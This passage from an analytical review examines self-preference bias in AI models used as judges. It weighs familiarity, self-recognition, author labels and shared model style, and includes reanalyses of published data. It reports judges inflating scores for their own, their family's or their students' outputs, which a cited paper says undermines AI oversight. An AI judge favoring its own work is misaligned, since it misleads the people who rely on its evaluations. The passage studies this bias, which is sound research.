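A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 has the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench. Its own code failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38.0%. The average for models from other families was 1.9%, so the ratio is about 20.

To test whether familiarity explains self-preference, the study sorted the outputs of all twelve models into quarters by their perplexity for each judge, then recalculated the ratio within each quarter. If it did, the ratio would fall to 1. The test covers only the nine open-weight judges, so the judge with the largest bias is missing, as with GPT-4. Only the lowest-perplexity quarter is informative, because few of the judges' own outputs fall into the others. In the third quarter on LiveCodeBench, for example, the ratio is 17.63 with a 95% interval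 from 0 to 44.17.

The next table compares the results for the most predictable quarter with a simple average of the nine judges' ordinary ratios. IFEval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". HealthBench contains medical conversations and uses the majority of five judges as the standard.

| Test | Average ratio, all outputs | Ratio in the most predictable quarter | 95% interval |
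|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |
| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |

The study takes the ratios of 1.48 and 1.03 as evidence against the hypothesis, but only the LiveCodeBench result is strong evidence. On HealthBench, these nine judges had no self-preference on average to begin with, so there was no bias to explain. On IFEval, they had a little, but it disappeared in the most predictable quarter, as the hypothesis predicts. The study may have combined the judges' results differently from a simple average, so small differences between the two columns mean little.

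Even on LiveCodeBench, a quarter of all outputs covers a wide range of perplexity. If a judge's own code falls at the most predictable end of that range, the outputs being compared still aren't equally predictable, and familiarity could explain some of the remaining bias.

Length made a bigger difference. Across all twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest. The study suggests that long outputs are harder to evaluate. Length also affects perplexity, so any study of one needs to control for the other.

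The study also asked the judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognized and 0.72 for those it didn't. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and smaller still on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09). This seems to favor self-recognition over familiarity as an explanation, but the comparison didn't control for perplexity, and a judge may well say it wrote a text because it finds the text predictable. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that changing only the author label on a text changed its scores.

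### Models from the same family

Models from one family share much of their training, so text from one should be familiar to the others. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this to study familiarity without having any judge rate its own text. The judges and writers came from four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, each family's judge compared every pair of the four families' answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments.

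Awuni and colleagues show that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families mostly measures answer quality. The results of this comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the families' answers, and made Qwen look very biased (0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004). They instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, so Qwen's family preference is 7.6 percentage points. Yi's is also 7.6, Gemma's is 8.4 and Llama's is 3.4, and the overall figure is 6.7. Because all the judges saw the same answers, a quality difference that every judge can detect can't produce this effect.

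The judges assigned much higher probability to text from their own model families. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for that text and −1.38 for text from other families, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

Awuni and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts how much support an answer gets. With controls for quality, style and length, coming from the judge's family multiplied an answer's odds of support by about 1.35 (a coefficient of 0.299). Adding the difference in predictability between the two answers cut the coefficient by 61%, to 0.116, which multiplies the odds by about 1.12. The remaining effect was still statistically significant. Adding human judgments of quality didn't reduce the family effect. On 248 pairs with an agreed human verdict, the coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382. Human judgment was a noisy standard, though, as the two annotators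 agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs they labeled.

This is the best support for the familiarity hypothesis among the 2026 studies, but the measure of predictability is crude because it covers only the first 400 characters (a few sentences) of each answer. The opening may reflect a model's habits, such as restating the question, more than the predictability of the whole answer.

### Answers in different languages

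Translation can change how familiar a text is to a model while keeping its content nearly the same. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. They showed seven judges a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, and told them to ignore the language. Most judges still favored English answers when the question was in English. Models train on a lot of English text, so the researchers asked whether a preference for low perplexity explained this bias.

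An answer taken from a test may have high perplexity only because the model would have phrased it differently. To control for this, they had the judge answer the question freely, had GPT-4.1 rewrite both test answers in the style of that response, and measured perplexity over only the words that carried the answer.

The detailed results are for M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge text in many languages. When it compared English and Chinese answers, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge leaned toward the answer with lower perplexity, as the hypothesis predicts, but a straight-line relationship accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in its preference (the square of the correlation). At the same difference in perplexity, its preference still depended on the languages of the two answers.

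Zhou and colleagues also compared a regression on perplexity alone with one on perplexity and language. Adding language improved the predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. So the judge's treatment of Yoruba answers is especially hard to explain by perplexity.

Part of this gap may come from the measurements. If perplexity is measured with noise, its correlation with preference will look weaker than it is, and some of its effect will be wrongly attributed to the language. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that they couldn't check all of GPT-4.1's rewritten answers or remove every mismatch in style. Comparing perplexity across languages is also questionable, because models tend to split words from rarer languages into many small pieces, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to guess. A Yoruba answer and an English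 one can have the same perplexity per token even though the model is far less proficient in Yoruba.

### Correlation, adjustment and cause

Most of these studies test whether judges favor low-perplexity text, or whether a bias shrinks after adjusting for perplexity. Neither result shows that perplexity causes the bias, because predictable text differs from unpredictable text in other ways. It is often more fluent. It may also be more often correct, and Chen and colleagues found that much of strong models' preference for their own answers is justified. Comparing judges with people helps only partly, because a judge that gives fluency more weight than people do will overrate fluent text, and the result will look the same as a bias toward predictable text.

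Shared style is a particular problem for the 61% figure. An imaginary judge that does not use perplexity might approve 60% of answers with a numbered list and 40% of answers without one. If its own family used lists in 80% of answers and other families in 30%, it would approve 56% of its family's answers and 46% of the others', a gap of 10 points.

This judge would also have written lists, so it assigns them low perplexity. Suppose that 90% of answers with lists have low perplexity and 90% of answers without lists have high perplexity. If a researcher compares only answers with low perplexity, the gap between the families shrinks to about 4 points, and among answers with high perplexity it is about 5 points. Because perplexity is a rough indicator of which answers have lists, adjusting for it removes about half of the family effect or more, even though perplexity had no influence on any verdict.

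The adjustment can also understate the role of perplexity. If perplexity were the only cause, but a study measured it from just the first 400 characters, the adjustment would miss part of its effect, and that part would look like a separate family bias. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the effect, and they point out that coefficients in this kind of regression can change for purely mathematical reasons when a researcher adds a variable. For these reasons, the remaining 39% doesn't measure how much of the effect familiarity fails to explain.

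Similar models may also share opinions and mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used models' answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how similar they were. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong, and every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. A judge that shares a writer's mistaken belief will probably accept a sentence stating that belief as true and also assign it low perplexity.

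Predictability and quality don't always go together, so researchers can partly separate them. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) found that reviewers of 8,005 conference papers rated the less predictable ones slightly higher, and that award-winning papers had higher perplexity. The correlation with ratings was tiny, as low as 0.03 for some of the models used to measure perplexity. Very predictable text can also be bad. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) compared two models that write many tokens at once. In one test, one model's text had a perplexity 4.6 times lower than the other's but no better quality ratings, and it often repeated chunks of sensible sentences. The perplexities came from other models, not from the judge, but the result makes it unlikely that judges simply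 reward whatever is easiest to predict.

Awuni and colleagues say that a direct test would change how predictable a text is without changing its quality. This is hard to do. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried it with short stories, but the methods that made one model's stories less predictable also broke some of them. Too few intact stories were left for a clean comparison.

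## Do judges favor text because they recognize it as their own?

A judge may overrate its own text because it recognizes the text as its own. The judge must be able to distinguish its writing from others', an ability called self-recognition, and that recognition must raise the score it gives. A judge that always identified its own text but scored it fairly would have self-recognition without self-preference.

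Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed and tested this explanation in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They define recognition in what they call a "prosaic" way, as a model's ability to tell its own text from other text by any means, and don't claim that the model has a concept of itself. A judge that identified its own text only by its low perplexity would therefore count as recognizing it. This makes recognition hard to separate from familiarity unless researchers also find out how the judge tells texts apart.

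### Three models and 2,000 news articles

Panickssery and colleagues took 2,000 news articles with human-written summaries. The BBC articles had one-sentence summaries, and the CNN and Daily Mail articles had three or four short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model also summarized the articles. The researchers then showed each model an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and asked either which one it wrote or which one it preferred. The score is the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the summaries, so 0.5 is chance.

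GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The other two models were close to chance, with recognition scores between 0.48 and 0.54. Llama 2's score means little, because the model reversed 89% of its choices when the two summaries swapped places, compared with 25% for GPT-4. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. They did much worse when shown a single summary and asked whether they had written it. GPT-4 nearly always answered no, giving an average probability of 0.04 to having written its own summaries and 0.20 to having written Llama 2's.

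GPT-4 also preferred its own summaries, scoring 0.71 on the BBC articles and 0.91 on the CNN set. In 900 comparisons by human annotators, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 57% of the time and Llama 2 63% of the time, and GPT-3.5 beat Llama 2 58% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's preference was out of proportion to the real differences in quality. The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-4's averages include contests with human-written summaries, where its self-preference was strongest. It also doesn't account for the possibility, raised by Roytburg and colleagues, that a judge's uncertainty about quality can look like self-preference.

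### Training models to recognize themselves

The main evidence for the causal claim comes from fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow task. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify the summaries they had written, then tested them on different articles. They report that both models were more than 90% accurate after training on 500 articles. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. However, the 90% figure is hard to reconcile with Llama 2's published scores, none of which is above 0.80 after the full training, although those scores measure average confidence rather than accuracy.

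They also ran controls to check whether training on any task would have had this effect. They trained the same models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one, and also to always answer "1" or to answer at random. The next table gives some of the results for GPT-3.5 on the CNN set.

| What GPT-3.5 trained on | Score for "which did you write?" | Score for "which do you prefer?" |
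|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, CNN set | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Recognition, BBC articles | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Readability, CNN set | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Length, CNN set | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowel count, CNN set | 0.176 | 0.171 |

The control models fall on the same line as the others, and Panickssery and colleagues conclude that these confounders can't explain the correlation. But the controls fit another explanation at least as well. Training a model to find the longer summary taught it nothing about authorship, but its answers to both questions still moved far in the same direction.

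The model may have kept doing what it was trained to do. The prompts for the two questions are almost identical, down to the instruction to reply with only "1" or "2". If GPT-3.5's own summaries tended to be shorter, a model that picks the longer summary regardless of the question will score far below 0.5 on both. A model trained to pick its own summary may also keep picking it when the last line is changed to a question about preference. The self-preference score would then just repeat the recognition score. The two scores are within 0.02 of each other in every trained row of the table, although the gap reached 0.10 in some other runs.

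Confidence may also affect both recognition and preference scores. Training on recognition made the models' answers more extreme. If the control tasks did the same, they would push both scores further from 0.5 in whichever direction the model already leaned. GPT-3.5 leaned slightly against its own CNN summaries before training. One result for Llama 2 also suggests that these scores can change for reasons unrelated to recognition. After training on the CNN set to always answer "1", Llama 2 scored 0.949 for recognition and 0.933 for preference on that set. After training to recognize its own summaries from the same set, it scored 0.592 and 0.500.

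Panickssery and colleagues ruled out one form of reverse causation. Training models to recognize their own text could have improved their summaries, which would justify rating them higher, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training. Panickssery and colleagues still call their evidence initial and say that the correlation alone doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias. They suggest paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognizes it, then measuring the model's preference for it again. The style rewriting in *Beyond the Surface* comes close to this test, but rewriting a text also changes its perplexity.

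### Does "mine" mean "best"?

Cause and effect could also run the other way. A model that can't tell which text it wrote may just name the one it thinks is better. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this in ten models. The researchers had each model write "security questions" whose answers should help it recognize itself. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose. After the researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, each model had to pick its own answer out of two, three or five.

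When Davidson and colleagues asked models which answer they had written, some did well, but others picked their own less than half the time. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's in about 88% of pairs, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's in only about 30%. If both models recognized their own writing, both figures would be above 50%. Most models roughly agreed on whose answers to pick, and the order resembled public rankings of the models' ability, except for GPT-4. The overall pattern stayed the same when the question was which answer the models preferred.

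The correlation between self-recognition and self-preference on news summaries could arise without self-favoritism. If a model picks the better summary both when asked which one it wrote and when asked which one is better, its two scores will rise and fall together. The same doubt applies to the finding in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that judges were more lenient toward code they recognized as theirs, because a judge may label code as its own because it rates that code highly.

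*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) also tested ten models, on texts of about 100 and 500 words. When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though these had written only 40% of the texts, and only four of the ten models ever named themselves. Their written reasoning often linked good writing with GPT and Claude. Some of it was about whether the models themselves existed. For example, one GPT-5 answer ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the grounds that it hadn't been released yet.

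The models also answered yes or no when asked whether they had written a text. They were right 82.1% of the time on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. Bai and colleagues count this as failure because a model that always said no would be right 90% of the time. But accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model can score below 90% and still partly distinguish its own texts from others. For example, a model that said yes to half of its own texts and a quarter of everyone else's would be twice as likely to claim a text it wrote as one it didn't, but it would be right only 72.5% of the time. The ten-way test is better evidence of failure, although its results also depend on what a model believes about the other models on the list.

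Part of the disagreement comes from whether models see texts in pairs or one at a time. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were about 80% accurate or better on every dataset when they compared two texts, but most models were close to chance when they saw one text at a time. Pairs are easier partly because a model can follow a simple rule, such as picking the longer text. *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked models to pick out their own code. Models whose code was longer than the rival's in 89% to 97% of pairs were right 79% to 84% of the time, while those whose code was longer in only 2% to 11% of pairs were right 29% to 41% of the time. Across 14 pairings of models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was longer. High accuracy on pairs may therefore only mean that the model picks the longer text and that this text happens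 to be its own.

### Do models use perplexity to recognize their text?

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested whether Llama 3 8B can recognize its own text. It seemed to do so very well at first, but its text was often longer than the alternative. When they removed this cue by trimming all texts to the same length, the model could mostly no longer tell its text from other chat models' text, though it could still tell it from human text.

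Ackerman and Panickssery ran the same tests on the base model. Shown one text at a time, the chat model separated its own text from human text in 57.2%, 61.0%, 52.3% and 65.8% of cases on four datasets, and only the third result was indistinguishable from chance. The base model's results were all between 48.5% and 50.3%. In one test with untrimmed pairs, the base model used length as a cue but picked the shorter text as its own, although its texts were longer. The researchers conclude that the chat model learned during post-training what its own writing is like. However, the base model's failure is hard to interpret, because a base model continues documents and may not consistently treat "you" in the question as referring to itself.

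The perplexity test matters most for the familiarity hypothesis. On a set of text continuations, the chat model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs. The model could have answered almost perfectly by picking the more predictable text, but the correlation between relative perplexity and its answers was −0.04 on that set and at most 0.16 in any comparison. At least for this model, whether it claims a text as its own is largely unrelated to how predictable the text is to it. Low perplexity also isn't always a reliable sign that a model wrote a text. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), one small Mistral model tended to assign lower perplexity to human news summaries than to its own.

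Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the model's internal activity that was stronger when the model correctly labeled a text as its own. Adding this signal made the model label almost any text as its own, and removing it cut the rate of such labels from about 50% to under 30%. Cheerful, conversational text activated the signal most, while unpleasant or very technical text had the opposite effect. The model may therefore be recognizing the typical style of a chat assistant, which many other models share.

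G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, suggest how perplexity could still matter. They measured how uncertain a model was about the next token while it read different texts. Each of five post-trained models was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's, while two base models, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo-3 32B, showed almost no such gap. The gap in the post-trained models comes partly from an internal signal that tracks how surprising each incoming token is. They then tested whether the Llama chat model could report that someone else had written the opening of its answer. It often could, by comparing the text with an internal record of what it had planned to write. Altering only the part of its activity that carried surprise did not change its report.

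A model can react to familiar text without being able to say that it wrote it, and G. and Lindsey think this may reconcile the conflicting findings. Neither of their tests had models rate quality, so it is still unclear whether a judge's scores depend on familiarity or on recognizing the text as its own.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a similar gap between the information models have and the answers they give. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote short German chat messages, which models then had to label as human or AI. GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Opus at most 14%. Yet Opus's confidence ratings usually ranked AI messages as more AI-like than human ones. In six families of open models, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated human from AI text well, while the models' own answers did not. A judge that wrongly answers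 a direct question about authorship may therefore still have information about authorship that could influence its scores.

### Changing only the author's name

With author labels, a judge doesn't need to recognize its own text. Panickssery and colleagues labeled each summary with its source in brackets, then swapped the names. On the BBC articles, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46, so both now leaned toward the text labeled as their own. On the CNN set, GPT-4's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, so it still preferred its own text even under another model's name. The swap had no effect on Llama 2 on either set.

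Real model names also carry reputations. GPT-4 may favor a summary labeled "GPT-4" because its training data included praise of GPT-4. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge text under true and false labels. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model wrote the text. This label effect would look like self-preference in Claude and the reverse in Gemini, even if neither model's scores depended on which text was its own.

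*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removes both names and writing style as cues. Chae and colleagues gave ten models a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style, and had them choose 20 that would make a good story. Each model did this 30 times. The judges scored only these selections, so no model graded its own prose. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

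In the first experiment, the judges scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, without labels. With controls for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, judges scored their own selections 0.18 points higher on average. This effect came from two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores. Without those two, the average difference was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06), and the remaining judges scored their own selections slightly lower on originality. But opposite biases can cancel out in an average, and a statistical model that allowed the bias to differ between judges showed large differences.

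The second experiment used pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one its own and one another model's. The judge scored each selection again under the label "your own selection" and under the label "another language model". Scores averaged 0.43 points higher under the "own" label, while the selection's true source made no measurable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six scored above their unlabeled baseline with that label and below it with the other. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores under the "own" label but didn't lower them under the other, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores under the "another language model" label but didn't raise them under the "own" label.

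The researchers repeated the second experiment with 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Because feasibility fell, the label does more than give the judge's own work a bonus. It may also lead the judge to treat its own ideas as, for instance, novel but hard to carry out.

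These results show that judges respond to a stated identity. They can't show a preference for predictable text, because the judge scores the same words under both labels, and any bonus for predictable wording would go to both. The label may slightly change the model's predictions for the words after it, but the experiments didn't measure this. The results also don't show that a judge identifies the author without a label. Suppose a label raises a score by 0.43 points, and a judge without labels classifies 60% of its own texts and 40% of other texts as its own. If that classification has the same effect as a label, its own texts gain only 0.43 × (0.60 − 0.40), or about 0.09 points, over other texts. With recognition this weak, even a strong response to labels would cause little bias in ordinary judging.

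Some models get a similar cue from the layout of a conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same text in a message marked as the model's, the user's or the system's. When asked who wrote it, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 if the message was marked as its own and at most 0.07 otherwise. Seven of the 25 models tested could identify their own messages this way. A judge usually reads all the candidate answers inside a user's message, so this cue wouldn't mark any of them as its own.

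Labels seem to matter much less with ordinary text and current models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges showed the bias, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges also ranked the answers to 200 of the questions with the models' names attached, and the average bias on those questions fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

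This may be because the judges had already recognized their own answers, so the names told them nothing new, or because recognition has little to do with the bias. The poor results on recognizing single texts support the second explanation. Ansari and colleagues also favor it, attributing the bias to features such as style, formatting and ways of reasoning. Their measure can't distinguish a judge that favors its own work from one that favors, say, long answers with many citations and also writes them. Without labels, a clear bias appeared when models judged full answers, but not when they judged selections of ready-made sentences. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that the bias seen without labels depends on something in the wording.

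## Do models prefer their own text or any model's text?

If a judge favors some feature of its own wording, it should also favor that feature in other models' text. So a judge may pick its own text over a person's for either of two reasons. It may give its own text a bonus that other models' text doesn't get (an *own-model premium*), or models in general may favor model-written text more than people do (a *shared preference*). To tell these apart, researchers need several models to judge each other's texts as well as their own.

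### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a description written by people (a product listing, an abstract or a Wikipedia plot summary). Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) then wrote their own. They wrote product listings from the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, abstracts from the full text of the paper without its abstract, and plot summaries from only the film's title and year.

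The same five models saw a human-written and a model-written description of each item, in both orders and without author labels. They chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to buy. Research assistants did the same task for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the model's description.

| Items | Writer | People | Models |
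|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The difference is largest for products, where all five models chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. There is no difference for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

The human figures are the weakest part of the study because they come from only 13 assistants, six for each type of item. Unlike the models, the assistants could also say that they had no preference. In Laurito and colleagues' 2024 preprint, people chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions 94 times, the human ones 185 times and neither 42 times. The reported share for GPT-3.5 is 29%. Without the undecided answers it is 34%, still far below the models' rate.

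A different group of people might also have chosen differently. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts training and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts written by people with excerpts written by prompted models. The trained readers strongly favored the human writing, while the general readers rated the AI excerpts higher for quality. This variation between groups makes the smaller differences for papers and films hard to interpret, but only a very unusual group would explain the gap between 36% and 89%.

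In the published letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the models may be reacting to style rather than to who wrote the text. Yu added that model-written text may be more polished, especially compared with amateur writing, and that preferring effective communication isn't necessarily prejudice.

Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that experts had typically written the product descriptions and abstracts. They had also allowed for real differences in quality by counting as bias only how much more models preferred model text than people did. They argued that if a text is effective on models but not on people, that is the bias they set out to measure. They largely agreed with Yu et al. that style may be the cause, and described a possible "halo effect" in which a model rates a product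 more highly because its description is in a typical AI style.

Liking model-written text is also different from liking models as authors. In *everyone prefers human writers even ai* (2025), from the Center for Digital Humanities at Princeton, people and models compared texts with true or false author labels. Both favored text labeled as human, and the models' bias was 2.5 times as strong as people's.

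### Testing for an own-model premium

The preprint had the subtitle *Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content*, but the journal version dropped "their own". Żatuchin used the study's public data, with 21,828 valid choices, to test that narrower claim. For each type of item, the results form a table with five writers as rows and five selectors (the models doing the choosing) as columns. Each cell is the share of choices in which selector j picked writer i's text over the human text. Żatuchin models it like this:

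share(i, j) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ × [i = j] + error

Here μ is the overall level, aᵢ is how much selectors generally like writer i's text, and bⱼ is how much selector j generally likes model-written text. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ, the own-model premium, is how much more a model likes its own text than the other terms predict.

There is a simple way to calculate γ. Each writer appears once on the diagonal, where models judge their own text, and four times off it, and so does each selector. The average writer effect and the average selector effect are therefore the same on and off the diagonal, and they cancel when we subtract:

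γ = mean of the diagonal cells − mean of the other cells

Here is an invented example with two models, X and Y:

| | X as selector | Y as selector |
|---|---|---|
| X's text | 90% | 80% |
| Y's text | 70% | 60% |

Both models pick X's text 20 points more often than Y's. X picks its own text 90% of the time and Y's 70%, while Y picks X's text 80% of the time and its own 60%. On average, the models pick their own text and each other's text equally often, 75% of the time, so these rates show no overall self-preference.

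Żatuchin used a permutation test to check whether a premium could be due to chance. If it makes no difference that a selector is judging its own text, shuffling the selectors' names should give similar premiums. Five names can go in 120 orders, including the true one. The p-value is the share of those orders that give a premium at least as large as the observed one. The last column shows the smallest true premium that the test would detect 80% of the time.

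| Items | Own text | Other models' text | Premium | p | Detectable premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0.24 | 0.045 |
| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.74 | 0.046 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 0.07 | 0.085 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | 0.14 | 0.034 |

For the three types together, the 95% interval for a model's extra preference for its own text runs from −0.008 to 0.046. An extra preference of two or three percentage points could therefore exist, but it would be much smaller than the preference the models share. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. The model that wrote the text showed the strongest preference for it in only 4 of the 15 rows, and chance alone would give about 3.

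Films come closest to showing a premium, possibly because the models had only a title and a year and had to summarize the plot from memory. A model's summary would then match what it remembered when it later chose between the two texts, which might lead it to favor its own.

Comparing whole cells is safer than treating every choice as a separate piece of evidence, because cells vary much more than the choice-level analysis assumes. For example, GPT-3.5 picked GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time in three runs of the same test, and more choices from the same five models don't average out quirks like this. Żatuchin also tried the choice-level analysis, which gave a very different answer, with the premium for all three types together nearly four standard errors above zero.

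Position bias can also distort individual results. When Llama judged its own product descriptions, the order in which they were shown decided 72% of the items, compared with 26% for other models' descriptions. This lowered its rate of picking its own text from 83% to 63%. Mixtral's results were distorted in the opposite direction. The two distortions largely cancelled out, and removing the items decided by order left the average difference between own and other text almost unchanged. Only four rows had the data to check whether position bias depends on whose text is being judged. In two of them it clearly did, although Żatuchin concludes that it doesn't.

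The average could also be near zero because models have opposite biases that cancel out, as in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where individual judges' self-preference had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points. Five models are too few to tell whether one of them favors itself.

Żatuchin discloses a commercial interest in the question, as the head of Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. The answer matters to the business because a single text can appeal to all models if they share the same preferences, but if each prefers its own style, a text that suits one may do worse with the others. However, the calculation uses public data, so others can check it.

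### A larger premium, mixed with prior belief

Żatuchin ran the same test on results from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, and found a much larger premium. Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 a question with two short passages, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model. The passages led to different answers, and in the set that Żatuchin used, only the Wikipedia passage led to the right one. If G is the share of answers that matched the model-written passage and W the share that matched Wikipedia, the bias is:

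bias = (G − W) / (G + W)

The bias averaged 0.595 when a model read its own passage and 0.447 when it read another model's, a difference of 0.148. This scale runs from −1 to 1, so the difference equals about 0.074 on the scale used for the product, paper and film results. The p-value is 0.042 (1 in 24), the lowest possible with four models.

Much of this seems to be a family effect. The bias averaged 0.555 when the passage came from the other model in the same family, and 0.393 when it came from the other family. Llama 2 7B even favored passages by Llama 2 13B over its own. Tan and colleagues built a separate set of questions for each pair of models, so the scores for different pairs are based on different questions.

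The results also can't fully separate a model's preference for its own text from its prior beliefs. Suppose a model misremembers the year of a battle and writes a passage with the wrong date. If it later reads that passage next to Wikipedia's and repeats the wrong date, it may be favoring its own text or just still believe the date. The product descriptions avoid most of this problem, because the models worked from the same facts as the human text.

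Tan and colleagues tried to remove the effect of belief. They asked each model the question without any passages and kept only the cases where its answer differed from both passages' answers. The models still strongly favored model-written passages. In these cases, the bias averages 0.575 for a model's own passages, 0.542 for its relative's and 0.434 for the other family's. The premium for a model's own passages falls to 0.104, or about 0.05 on the other scale. Pairing each Llama model with the other one's passages now gives a larger premium than the true pairing, which raises the p-value to 2 in 24, or 0.08. The filter may not fully remove the effect of belief, since a model may find an answer plausible even if it isn't its first choice.

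Some of the general preference for model-written passages had causes unrelated to authorship. These passages repeated more of the question's wording and were complete, while the Wikipedia passages were often cut off partway. When Tan and colleagues used longer model-written passages and cut them off after a sentence, the bias fell from 0.75 to 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.26 for Llama 2 13B.

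### Text from a judge's students

A model can also pick up another model's style by training on its output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether judges favor "student" models trained on the judges' own output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 requests. They trained a separate copy of the base model Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge the students against one another.

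Their score compares how often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge with how often it wins on average under the two teachers:

leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

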